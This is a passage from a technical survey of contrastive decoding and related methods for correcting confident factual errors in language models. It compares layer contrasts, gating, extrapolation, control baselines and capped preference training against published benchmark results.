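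The procedure is practical. *Beyond Hard Tokens* (2026) used it to test a new method for generating proteins, which might have worked only by sharpening the model's predictions. The control raised the temperature of the new method's distribution wherever it was sharper than the ordinary one, until the two entropies matched to within 0.0002 nats. With the model ESM3, the method kept about 80% of its gain, so sharpening could not explain most of it.

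The closest test of contrastive decoding used image captions, and its result is discouraging. *Rethinking the Effectiveness* replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise of the same mean and spread but kept the plausibility constraint. The scores below measure how often captions mention objects that aren't in the image, so lower is better.

| Decoding method, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Score |
|---|---|
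| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 |
| Matched random noise | 51.4 |
| Plausibility constraint alone | 53.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 |

The noise carried no information about the image, yet it did better than the contrast. On yes-or-no questions, adding one constant to the "Yes" score of every question raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three contrastive methods did. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* had already matched such methods by changing the prompt or shifting the output towards "Yes". These methods take their baselines from altered inputs, not intermediate layers, and none of the controls matched entropy. But the results show that a contrast can improve a benchmark score even when its token-by-token content is useless. The matched-entropy control would test whether this also happens with intermediate layers.

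### Contrasting only at uncertain steps

A fixed β applies the same strength to every token, including those the model was certain to get right. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, apply the contrast only where the model is unsure. They measure confidence at each step from the k most probable tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log p(j)

C is high when the runners-up are very improbable, and low when several tokens have similar probabilities. As the model reasons through a problem, the method compares C with its recent values and applies the weighted contrast if C is among the lowest of them. Otherwise, it decodes normally. The baseline comes from running the same model on its own reasoning with the high-confidence tokens replaced by meaningless placeholders, which makes its predictions flatter.

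They tested the method on four mathematics competitions with eight sampled solutions per problem. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Decoding | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 73.3% | 63.8% | 61.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | gated contrast | 77.1% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | ordinary | 73.8% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 44.6% |
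| Qwen3-8B | gated contrast | 78.8% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | ordinary | 79.6% | 68.8% | 72.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | gated contrast | 81.7% | 73.8% | 75.0% | 50.8% |

All twelve scores improved, by 1.7 to 5.0 points. The AIME 2025 gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Tang and colleagues chose the thresholds on that test before applying them to the others. The thresholds matter, since one of the four settings they tried gave Qwen3-8B no improvement. The main comparison also lacks a run that applies the same contrast at every step, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the gate.

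The gate leaves the contrast off when the model is confidently wrong, because C is high at those steps. The method may even reinforce such an error later. A wrong token chosen with high confidence stays in the ordinary context but is replaced by a placeholder in the baseline's context, so the subtraction amplifies that token's influence on later uncertain steps.

Huang and colleagues tested base models that made most of their errors with low confidence, so a gate would apply the contrast to those errors. But it would miss the many confident errors that post-training adds. These confident errors were most common on moderately obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

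The same behaviour can help in retrieval. If the model is confident and right with the document in its prompt, switching off the contrast prevents a false positive, much as the plausibility constraint does when only one token passes it. The gate should then measure confidence in the scored distribution, because a peaked baseline shows only that the model was confident without the document, possibly from outdated memory.

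### Learning when to contrast

A program can also use examples to learn where the contrast helps. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a small policy that chooses at each token between ordinary decoding and a layer contrast like DoLa's. The policy uses the hidden states and logits of several layers, which give it more information than the top probabilities alone.

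The training data label each token by whether the contrast should be on. The policy first learns to imitate these labels, then to maximise the total reward over a whole answer while avoiding choices that are rare in the data. The reward is 1 for correctly switching the contrast on, 2 for correctly leaving it off, −1 for an unnecessary contrast and −5 for a missed one. For a single step considered alone, if the contrast is needed with probability q, the expected reward is 2q − 1 for switching it on and 2 − 7q for leaving it off. The policy should therefore switch it on whenever q exceeds one third.

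| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, DoLa | GSM8K, learned gate | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, DoLa | StrategyQA, learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 56.2% | 63.2% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 75.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 60.1% | 57.0% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 67.4% | 72.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 53.2% | 51.1% | 59.0% | 73.5% | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.1% | 81.2% | 83.3% | 74.8% | 73.5% | 77.3% |

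The learned gate raised both scores in all four models, while DoLa lowered both in three of them. This is good evidence that constant use of the contrast caused some of DoLa's losses. Results were more mixed on 120 prompts for long factual answers, where a score combining the accuracy and number of stated facts rose from 88.4 to 91.7 in Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 89.6 to 88.2 in GLM-4-9B. Unlike DoLa, the method also requires someone to label data and train the policy.

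Because hidden states carry some information about whether a confident answer is right, the policy might detect confident errors that a probability threshold misses. Even then, switching on the contrast changes nothing if the top token is probable enough to be the only candidate, because Zhang and colleagues keep the plausibility constraint.

### Scaling a correction by confidence

In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) use a layer's confidence to scale a correction in models that answer questions about images. They measure how abruptly each layer's attention changes between neighbouring parts of the image. Their method subtracts the logits of the layer with the most abrupt changes, which they associate with the start of an error. It can also add the logits of the layer with the smoothest attention, weighted by a set maximum multiplied by that layer's highest token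 probability. If the maximum is 0.6, a layer whose top token has a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.54, and one at 0.3 gets 0.18.

This added correction is off by default, but Cao and colleagues used it for image captions. On the same measure of nonexistent objects as before, LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0 with ordinary decoding, 47.0 with the subtraction alone, 43.4 with the correction alone and 40.6 with both. Their ablation did not test a fixed weight, so it is unclear how much scaling by confidence helps.

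The confidence rule fails differently here, because it gives a layer more influence when its prediction is confident, whether or not that prediction is correct. In the hallucinated answers that Cao and colleagues analysed, the layer with the smoothest attention favoured the right answer only 43% of the time. When that layer confidently favours a wrong answer, the rule gives that answer the largest boost.

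### Extrapolating to a larger model

Gates leave the contrast itself unchanged. Chang and colleagues instead ask what the subtraction estimates, and conclude that it predicts the output of a much larger model. Their argument assumes that a token's logit changes in a straight line as the logarithm of model size grows. For a large model of size s_L and a small one of size s_S, subtracting the small model's logits with weight 1/T then gives the logits of a hypothetical model of size s_H, multiplied by 1 − 1/T, where

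log s_H = (T log s_L − log s_S) / (T − 1)

For Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, T = 4 corresponds to a model of about 32 billion parameters and T = 2 to one of about 680 billion. A stronger contrast therefore extrapolates further, which is one possible reason accuracy eventually falls as β rises.

A straight line in the logits can overshoot. In the paper's example, the clues in a question point to "Bees", and even a tiny model gets the answer. The large model also sees that "Invertebrates" is possible. With invented probabilities and T = 2:

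| Token | Small model | Large model | Contrastive score | Probability extended in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.16 | 0.70 |
| Invertebrates | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The contrast ranks "Invertebrates" first because its probability rose fiftyfold from near zero. Extrapolating the probabilities over the same distance keeps "Bees" far ahead. Chang and colleagues call this neglect of the easy answer "obvious blindness", which combines the false negative and the false positive that Li and colleagues described.

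The proposed remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, fits a curve to each token's probability across models of several sizes. The curve levels off as size increases, and its limit estimates what an infinitely large model would predict. Fitting curves during decoding would be slow, so the method fine-tunes the small model in advance until subtracting it gives roughly these limits. Decoding then takes the same amount of computation as an ordinary contrast. The fine-tuning used one million lines of Wikipedia.

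The table shows the perplexity of the right answer for Pythia-6.9B (lower is better), with the ordinary 12-billion-parameter model for comparison. QASC is a set of science questions that can come with or without the relevant facts.

| Test | Ordinary | Contrast | Asymptotic method | Pythia-12B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.264 | 2.237 | 2.132 | 2.188 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.380 | 6.176 | 5.882 | 8.140 |
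| QASC, question only | 8.127 | 7.741 | 7.766 | 7.612 |
| QASC, with facts | 5.702 | 5.693 | 5.020 | 4.783 |

The two QASC rows are the most informative. Without the facts, the asymptotic method is no better than the contrast. Adding the facts makes the answer more obvious, and the asymptotic method then clearly improves on ordinary decoding while the contrast barely does, as expected from the explanation. Both methods used the best temperature for each test, and the tests included only questions whose right answer was among the model's top 20 tokens, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary use.

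In one ablation, Chang and colleagues extrapolated the probabilities directly, without fine-tuning the small model. LAMBADA perplexity was 2.281, slightly worse than with ordinary decoding, so fine-tuning may contribute something that the fitted curves don't explain. In open-ended text from OPT-6.7B, the share of named entities missing from the relevant Wikipedia pages fell from 36.0% with the contrast to 32.3% with their method, but the share of continuations with severe repetition rose from 2.5% to 5.2%.

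Chang and colleagues suggest that layer contrasts extrapolate in a similar way, towards a model with more layers. In at least one model, Mistral-7B, the margin stays nearly flat through most of the layers and then rises within a few, so a straight line describes its change with depth poorly. Chang and colleagues also don't know whether their curves would fit post-trained models.

### Which control to change

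| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| An unlikely name or phrase replaces a right answer that is in the document | The baseline gives the replacement almost no probability | Lower β or soften the baseline, then compare an intermediate layer at matched entropy |
| The output turns to gibberish | Implausible tokens have the highest log-ratios | Add a plausibility constraint, or raise α |
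| The contrast changes almost no answers | The baseline is nearly uniform, or only one token passes the constraint | Check the readout and count the surviving tokens before raising β |
| Easy answers lose to rarer ones | Both distributions already favour the easy answer | Lower β, switch off the contrast at confident steps, or extrapolate probabilities |
| A higher β makes the same errors worse | The baseline favours the wrong token less than the scored distribution does | Change the baseline, since no β will help |
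| Confident errors survive unchanged | The gate or the constraint excludes every alternative | Find out which one is responsible, then check whether the baseline would rank the right token first without it |
| A gain over sampling disappears under greedy decoding | The constraint is making sampling nearly greedy | Use greedy decoding or the constraint alone as the comparison |
| The best β differs greatly between layers | The layers differ in flatness | Compare the layers at matched entropy |

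## Testing whether the contrast corrects errors

A change in benchmark score is a net result. If a contrast raises accuracy by two points, it may have corrected 2% of the answers and left the rest alone, or corrected 10% and made another 8% wrong. Telling these cases apart requires running the same questions with and without the contrast, then counting the wrong answers that became right and the right answers that became wrong.

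### Setting up a fair comparison

Tests should count refusals separately from corrections. Huang and colleagues count an error as removed if the model corrects it, hedges or declines to answer. By that measure, asking a TÜLU 3 version of LLaMA-3.1-8B to review its own answers removed 99.5% of its confident errors. But the model declined to answer almost everything, so it kept only 1.9% of its right answers.

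The mix of questions matters too. Tests often use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, although confident right answers are far more common in practice. If a method corrects a share r of E errors and loses a share l of C right answers, then

net gain = r · E − l · C

The post-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B gave 4,996 confident right answers and 596 confident errors. A method that turned 3% of those right answers into errors would lose about 150, so it would have to correct about a quarter of the original errors to break even.

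Researchers should choose the layer and contrast strength on one set of questions and report results on another. If they try many settings on the same questions, part of the best setting's lead is due to chance. They should also check whether a simpler method produces the same score.

| Simpler change | What an equal score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, run again | The prompt, the answer parser or numerical noise changed the answers |
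| Plausibility constraint alone | The gain came from excluding unlikely tokens |
| Repetition penalty alone | The gain came from discouraging repeated words |
| Final layer softened to the same entropy | The baseline's flatness matters, not its ranking of the tokens |
| One constant shift for every question | The contrast changes a general preference, not individual errors |

### Five defences against confident errors

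Huang and colleagues tested five defences on the confident errors of the post-trained LLaMA-3-8B. They required each method to keep at least 97% of the confident right answers.

| Defence | Errors left, out of 324 | Errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that invites "I do not know" | 306 | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to review its answer | 308 | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Agreement among 10 sampled answers | 302 | 6.8% | 97.4% |
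| DoLa | 297 | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Rejecting high-entropy answers | 308 | 4.8% | 97.0% |

DoLa removed the most errors, but it led sampling by only five answers. It did not come first on any of the four other models that Huang and colleagues tested in more detail. On those four, they also reran greedy decoding as a control.

| Model | Errors removed by greedy rerun | Errors removed by DoLa | Right answers kept by DoLa | DoLa's net gain |
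|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 6.2% | 99.5% | +34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.7% | 80.5% | −83 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 99.0% | +14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TÜLU 3 | 0.5% | 2.2% | 98.3% | +2 |

The greedy rerun should have removed no errors, because greedy decoding produced them. Small differences in the prompt or the answer parser probably account for the changes in the rerun and for nearly all of DoLa's apparent effect in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Across the four models, the paper's counts imply that DoLa removed 100 errors and lost 133 right answers, while the rerun removed 46 errors and lost 8 right answers.

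The 8.3% figure for LLaMA-3-8B is also uncertain. The detailed results list 8.3% as the score of entropy-based rejection in Mistral-7B and the 65.2% retention under Qwen3-8B, so the summary may wrongly combine results from different models.

The tested contrast was a simplified version of DoLa. It subtracted 0.2 times the logits of a fixed layer near the top of the stack, whereas DoLa chooses a layer at each step and gives it full weight. A weight of 0.2 corresponds to β = 0.25 in the weighted score. The results are therefore evidence about weak contrasts with late layers. A separate sweep covers a broader range of settings.

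### A sweep of 24 settings

Huang and colleagues varied the layer, the weight and the form of the readout in Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, testing on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. They list eight of the 24 settings.

| Model | Layer subtracted | Readout | Weight | Errors corrected | Right answers kept | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31 | raw | 0.2 | 0.0% | 99.0% | −2 |
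| Mistral-7B | 31 | normalised | 0.5 | 1.5% | 97.0% | −3 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | normalised | 0.5 | 3.5% | 88.5% | −16 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | normalised | 0.5 | 11.0% | 92.0% | +6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | normalised | 0.2 | 2.0% | 100.0% | +4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | normalised | 0.5 | 4.0% | 55.5% | −81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | raw | 0.2 | 1.0% | 1.0% | −196 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | raw | 0.2 | 2.0% | 100.0% | +4 |

The best settings that met the 97% limit had net gains of only 2 to 4 answers. Layer 20 of Mistral-7B had a net gain of 6, correcting 22 errors and losing 16 right answers, but it kept too few right answers to meet the limit. Its gain could easily be due to chance, since 38 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about four times in ten.

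The result also depends on the equal mix of right and wrong answers. In the main comparison, the post-trained Mistral-7B gave 4,133 confident right answers and 1,366 confident errors. At the rates in the table, subtracting layer 20 would correct about 150 of those errors and lose about 330 of the right answers. A user could still prefer this if they valued correcting a confident error more than twice as much as keeping a right answer.

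A scaling problem may explain why Qwen3-8B collapsed when the method subtracted layer 35. If "raw" means that the readout omitted the final normalisation, a large hidden state would give layer 35 much larger logits than the final layer, and these could dominate the score even at a weight of 0.2.

### Why confident errors survive

The usual plausibility constraint keeps the top token whenever its probability is above 0.91. These errors have a confidence of 0.95 or more, but that figure is a geometric mean, so one token can fall below 0.91. In a three-token answer, no token can be below 0.857, and even at that probability another token would need more than half of the remaining probability to pass the constraint. Standard DoLa should therefore leave nearly all confident answers unchanged, whether they are right or wrong.

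Huang and colleagues' formula has no plausibility constraint. Removing the constraint is not a solution, because the contrast can then replace confident right answers as well as confident errors. In the sweep, a subtraction lost 198 of 200 right answers, which could hardly have happened with the constraint in place.

The gap condition explains why so few errors changed. At a weight of 0.2, the right token overtakes the wrong one only if the earlier layer scores the wrong token above the right one by more than five times the final layer's gap. In Mistral-7B's confident errors, the final gap averages 9.79 nats, so the earlier gap would have to exceed about 49 nats at that weight, or 19.6 at a weight of 0.5. A nearly flat earlier readout can't have gaps that large, so the contrast can correct only errors with an unusually small final gap.

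Other decoding choices also have little effect on post-trained models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) varied decoding settings on science and mathematics questions. Moving away from the default lowered post-trained models' scores by less than 10% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% for base models. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each of 1,000 questions at a temperature of 0.7, Mistral-7B repeated its confident error 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B 72%.

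### Missing facts and unreadable facts

Huang and colleagues argue instead that the intermediate layers never contained the right answer, so subtracting them cannot reveal it. Their proof assumes that an intermediate layer gives all plausible answers nearly equal logits, while the final layer puts the wrong one at least 3.8 nats ahead. They estimate that the subtraction can change that lead by only 0.3 to 0.6 nats, so the wrong answer still ranks first.

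The arithmetic is correct, but it depends only on the readout being flat, so the same result would follow if the layer contained the fact in a form the output head could not read. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) found such a case at layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B. When the model's own output head was applied directly to that layer, the acceptance rate, a measure of agreement with the full model, was between 0.003 and 0.014. A fitted linear map raised it to 0.638 on held-out answers. The layer therefore contained much of the information needed to predict the next token, but this doesn't show that it contained rare facts.

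The evidence that the models lack the relevant facts is strongest for obscure subjects. On PopQA, the right answer's first token ranked below 100th in about 35% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 19% of Qwen3-8B's. The right answer appeared in only 7.1% of Mistral-7B's new samples at a temperature of 0.7 and 5.9% of Qwen3-8B's.

The explanation is less convincing for better-known subjects. On TriviaQA, the right token was among the top five in 46% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 56% of Qwen3-8B's. Asked which country the Battle of Waterloo took place in, Qwen3-8B answered France with a confidence of 0.989. "Belgium" ranked second at layer 16 but had fallen to 18th by the second-to-last layer. If "France"'s lead over "Belgium" grew with depth, as these ranks suggest, subtracting layer 16 would increase that lead further. DoLa relies on the opposite pattern, in which the right token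 gains on the wrong one in later layers.

The paper's own probes are inconclusive. The main text cites them as evidence that the hidden states do not retain the right answer, but the appendix cites them as evidence that factual truth remains separable in those states. The probes detect errors without identifying the right answer, and they may partly measure how obscure a question is, since obscure questions produce more confident errors.

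Supplying the fact works much better than contrasting layers. Huang and colleagues took questions that Mistral-7B had confidently answered wrong and gave it a passage or database entry containing the answer. This corrected 57% of the errors, after subtracting a 10.7% improvement that came from the new prompt format. Another 32% remained wrong despite the evidence. A contrast with the model's memory might help in those cases if the evidence has at least raised the right answer's probability, but the experiment did not test this.

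### Replacing the contrast with a constant

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* tests more directly whether a contrast responds to errors. It uses 9,000 yes-or-no questions to test whether LLaVA-1.5-7B can tell if an object is in an image, and half of the questions are about absent objects. It compares three contrasts, all with β = 1, whose baselines come from adding noise to the image, adding a misleading instruction to the prompt, or keeping only the least informative parts of the image.

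On a yes-or-no question, the contrast adds a number to the log-odds of "Yes". To correct errors selectively, that number has to be lower when the object is absent than when it is present. The researchers ranked the model's "Yes" answers by how strongly each contrast pushed them towards "No", and measured how often a wrong "Yes" ranked above a right one. A random ranking would score 0.5. The noisy-image contrast scored 0.52, the misleading instruction 0.64 and the reduced image 0.69.

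An artificial shift, built from a probe that predicts whether the object is present, scored about 0.89 on the same measure, so the low scores are not due to an insensitive test. That probe worked well from layer 8, and another could recognise wrong "Yes" answers by layer 12. The noisy-image contrast had almost no average effect on the wrong answers through layer 12. Its effect peaked at layer 19, where it favoured "Yes" by 17.9 nats, and later layers reduced this to 3.3 nats.

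The researchers think information about the object cancels out because both runs contain it. This explanation fits the misleading instruction, where a probe on the baseline run scored 0.94. It fits the two altered images less well, because their baseline probes scored only 0.78 and 0.80, so some of the difference should survive the subtraction.

The final control replaced each contrast with one constant for all 9,000 questions. It tested both the contrast's own average and the constant that gave the highest accuracy.

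| Baseline | Greedy decoding | Contrast | Contrast's average as a constant | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 85.49% | 85.04% | 86.48% | 86.86% |
| Misleading instruction | 85.47% | 85.04% | 84.93% | 86.89% |
| Reduced image | 85.47% | 85.89% | 86.43% | 86.89% |

The best constant beat every contrast, even though a constant cannot distinguish one image from another. It worked because the model answered "Yes" to only 41% of the questions, when the correct answer was "Yes" for half of them. The researchers chose the best constant using the same questions they scored it on, which gives it a small advantage. The averages don't have this advantage, and they still beat the contrast in two of the three cases.

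The caption results are more mixed. Among the object words in the captions, the contrast raised the scores of nonexistent objects more often than it lowered them. This comparison is biased if the captions came from contrastive decoding, because a higher score makes a word more likely to appear. Among the ten leading candidates at each step, the contrast moved the scores of real and nonexistent objects in the same direction in seven of nine model-method combinations. The clearest exception was the reduced-image contrast in LLaVA-1.5, which raised the scores of 59% of the real objects and lowered those of 61% of the nonexistent ones.

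These numbers do not carry over directly to layer contrasts in text, because all three baselines come from altered inputs and the layer-by-layer analysis covers one model. The control still works unchanged on yes-or-no text questions such as StrategyQA. For open-ended text, adding the same constant to every token would leave the ranking unchanged, so the equivalent is a fixed adjustment for each token, such as the baseline's average log-probability over unrelated questions. If subtracting that average worked as well as subtracting the real baseline, the contrast would not be using anything specific to the question. The earlier experiment that added 20 to every token's logit, and nearly matched DoLa on TruthfulQA, is a simple text version of this control.

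### Reading the answer from a near-final layer

If the last layers sometimes replace a good prediction with a worse one, a decoder could use the earlier prediction directly. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called Confident Decoding, in *Deeper is Not Always Better*. At each token, the method searches backwards from the final layer for a nearby layer where entropy reaches a low point, and takes the next token from that layer's readout. It needs no training and adds less than 2% to decoding time.

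They argue that early layers form rough guesses, intermediate layers refine them, and the last layers can push the result towards generic words or wording that post-training favours. Their mathematical analysis bounds how much worse the selected layer can be than the best one. The bound assumes that readout noise is limited and that the disturbance from post-training dominates the last layers. These assumptions may not hold for every model or question.

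The project's summary of *Deeper is Not Always Better* reports gains of up to 22.4% on one difficulty level of the Omni-MATH mathematics test, 9.4 points on the LiveCodeBench programming test and 6.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. These are maximums, so the typical gain is smaller.

Success on reasoning tests does not show that the method would correct confident factual errors. In Huang and colleagues' examples, entropy falls almost to zero in the last layers for both right and wrong answers, so a search for low entropy would probably select the final layer. In the Waterloo example, "Belgium" ranked second at layer 16, so decoding from that layer would still have given another answer. The method is more promising when an intermediate layer ranks the right token first and the last layers displace it.

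### Penalising disagreement between middle layers

Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, use the middle layers to compare possible continuations. They assume that hidden states change less from layer to layer when the model is recalling a fact successfully. Their method, CoCoA, works as follows:

1. Find all tokens with at least 0.3 times the top token's probability. If there is only one, decode greedily.
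2. Otherwise, extend each candidate into a short span of text.
3. Average the hidden states over each span at every middle layer, which means layers 10 to 21 in a 32-layer model.
4. Measure how much the direction of this average changes between consecutive layers, or between each middle layer and the final one. This gives a disagreement score D.
5. Choose the span with the highest value of log p · (1 + αD), where p is the span's probability and α here sets the strength of the penalty.

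Suppose one span has a log-probability of −1.0 and a disagreement of 0.6, while another has a log-probability of −1.2 and a disagreement of 0.3. With α = 1, their scores are −1.60 and −1.56, so the method picks the second span even though it is less probable.

The first step prevents CoCoA from correcting most confident errors. If the top token's probability is above 1/1.3 (about 0.77), no other token can qualify. An answer of up to five tokens with an average confidence of 0.95 can't contain a token with a probability below 0.77, so CoCoA would leave it unchanged.

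The table gives the product of the truthful and informative percentages on written TruthfulQA answers, using disagreement between consecutive layers.

| Model | Greedy decoding | DoLa | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.8% | 44.1% | 50.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 49.9% | 48.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 32.1% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.7% | 27.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.2% | 34.3% | 51.9% |

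CoCoA beat DoLa on all five models but improved on greedy decoding on only two. Those two are instruction-tuned, while the Qwen models are base versions, so model size may not explain the difference.

Part of the gain comes from choosing among whole spans. Subbalakshmi and colleagues found that the Llama model's truthfulness was 66.0% with greedy decoding, 76.3% with span selection but no disagreement penalty, and 80.0% with the penalty added. Refusals, which count as truthful, also rose from 13.5% to 22.1%. Among the other answers, truthfulness was 60.7%, 71.9% and 73.7%, respectively. Adding the penalty improved informativeness more, from 55.4% to 62.8%.

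On GSM8K, the Llama model scored 71.8% with CoCoA and 70.6% with greedy decoding, a difference of about 16 problems. With Qwen2.5-14B, exact matches rose from 48.3% to 51.2% on Natural Questions but fell from 44.9% to 41.1% on NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts the model's memory. CoCoA took 32% longer than greedy decoding, and DoLa took 19% longer.

### Capping margins during preference training

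Huang and colleagues' own remedy acts before decoding. Standard preference training keeps rewarding a wider margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so they added a limit M:

loss = −log σ(min(λΔ, M))

M = M₀ · exp(−c · H_ref / log V)

As before, Δ is the margin between the two responses relative to the reference model, and λ sets the strength of the preference term. H_ref is the reference model's first-token entropy, and V is the vocabulary size. Once λΔ reaches M, the loss stops changing, so that pair no longer affects the weights. M is lower when the reference model is uncertain.

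With the main settings of M₀ = 3.8 and c = 1, the limit in Mistral-7B adapts only slightly to uncertainty, falling from 3.8 at zero entropy to 3.1 at 2 nats. In a test on 2,000 questions, standard training left 153 confident errors, a fixed limit left 142, and the adaptive versions left 138 to 143. Having a limit seems to matter more than how it adapts.

The main experiment further trained the post-trained Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs and tested it on all 22,267 questions. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors.

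| Epochs | Confident errors, standard | Confident errors, capped | Reduction | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 47.6% |

A small effect after one epoch is expected, because the slope of the standard loss has already fallen to about 4% of its initial value when λΔ reaches 3.8. The limit therefore removes only small updates, which have to accumulate over many epochs before removing them makes much difference.

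The 35.3% reduction comes mostly from damage that the cap prevented. After eight epochs, the capped model made only 3.5% fewer confident errors than the model it started from. Stopping standard training after one epoch would also have avoided most of the damage. Compared with this simpler early stopping, ten epochs of capped training gave 9.2% fewer confident errors at the same accuracy.

Changing λ is another simple alternative. After one epoch, standard training with λ = 0.2 produced 1,595 confident errors, almost the same as the 1,593 with the cap. At this stage, the cap has the advantage of making the error count less dependent on λ. At λ = 0.05, standard training produced 1,701 errors and capped training produced 1,599.

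Results in other models varied. In a TÜLU 3 version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, two epochs of standard training produced 132 confident errors, compared with 94 for capped training. In Qwen3-8B, where the margin barely grew, the cap gave no benefit. The cap didn't harm Mistral-7B's general ability in the tests reported. After ten epochs, the capped model scored 62.7% on the broad knowledge test MMLU and 51.6% on GSM8K, compared with 61.8% and 49.5% for standard training.

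Capped training may also make the remaining errors easier to detect. Among confident answers, final-layer entropy separated wrong from right with a score of 0.78 after capped training, compared with 0.62 after standard training. A user could then reject more errors while losing fewer right answers, but the model would still not supply correct answers to replace the rejected errors.

### Model sizes and families

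Most of these tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues measured confident errors in models of up to 14 billion parameters but did not try the decoding defences on the larger ones.

| Test | Models |
|---|---|
| Five defences (Huang and colleagues) | LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a TÜLU 3 version of it, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B |
| Sweep of 24 layer contrasts (Huang and colleagues) | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B |
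| Constant shift (*Rethinking the Effectiveness*) | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Confident Decoding (*Deeper is Not Always Better*) | Qwen3.5, Gemma-4 and gpt-oss families |
| CoCoA (Subbalakshmi and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters |
| Capped preference training (Huang and colleagues) | Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B |
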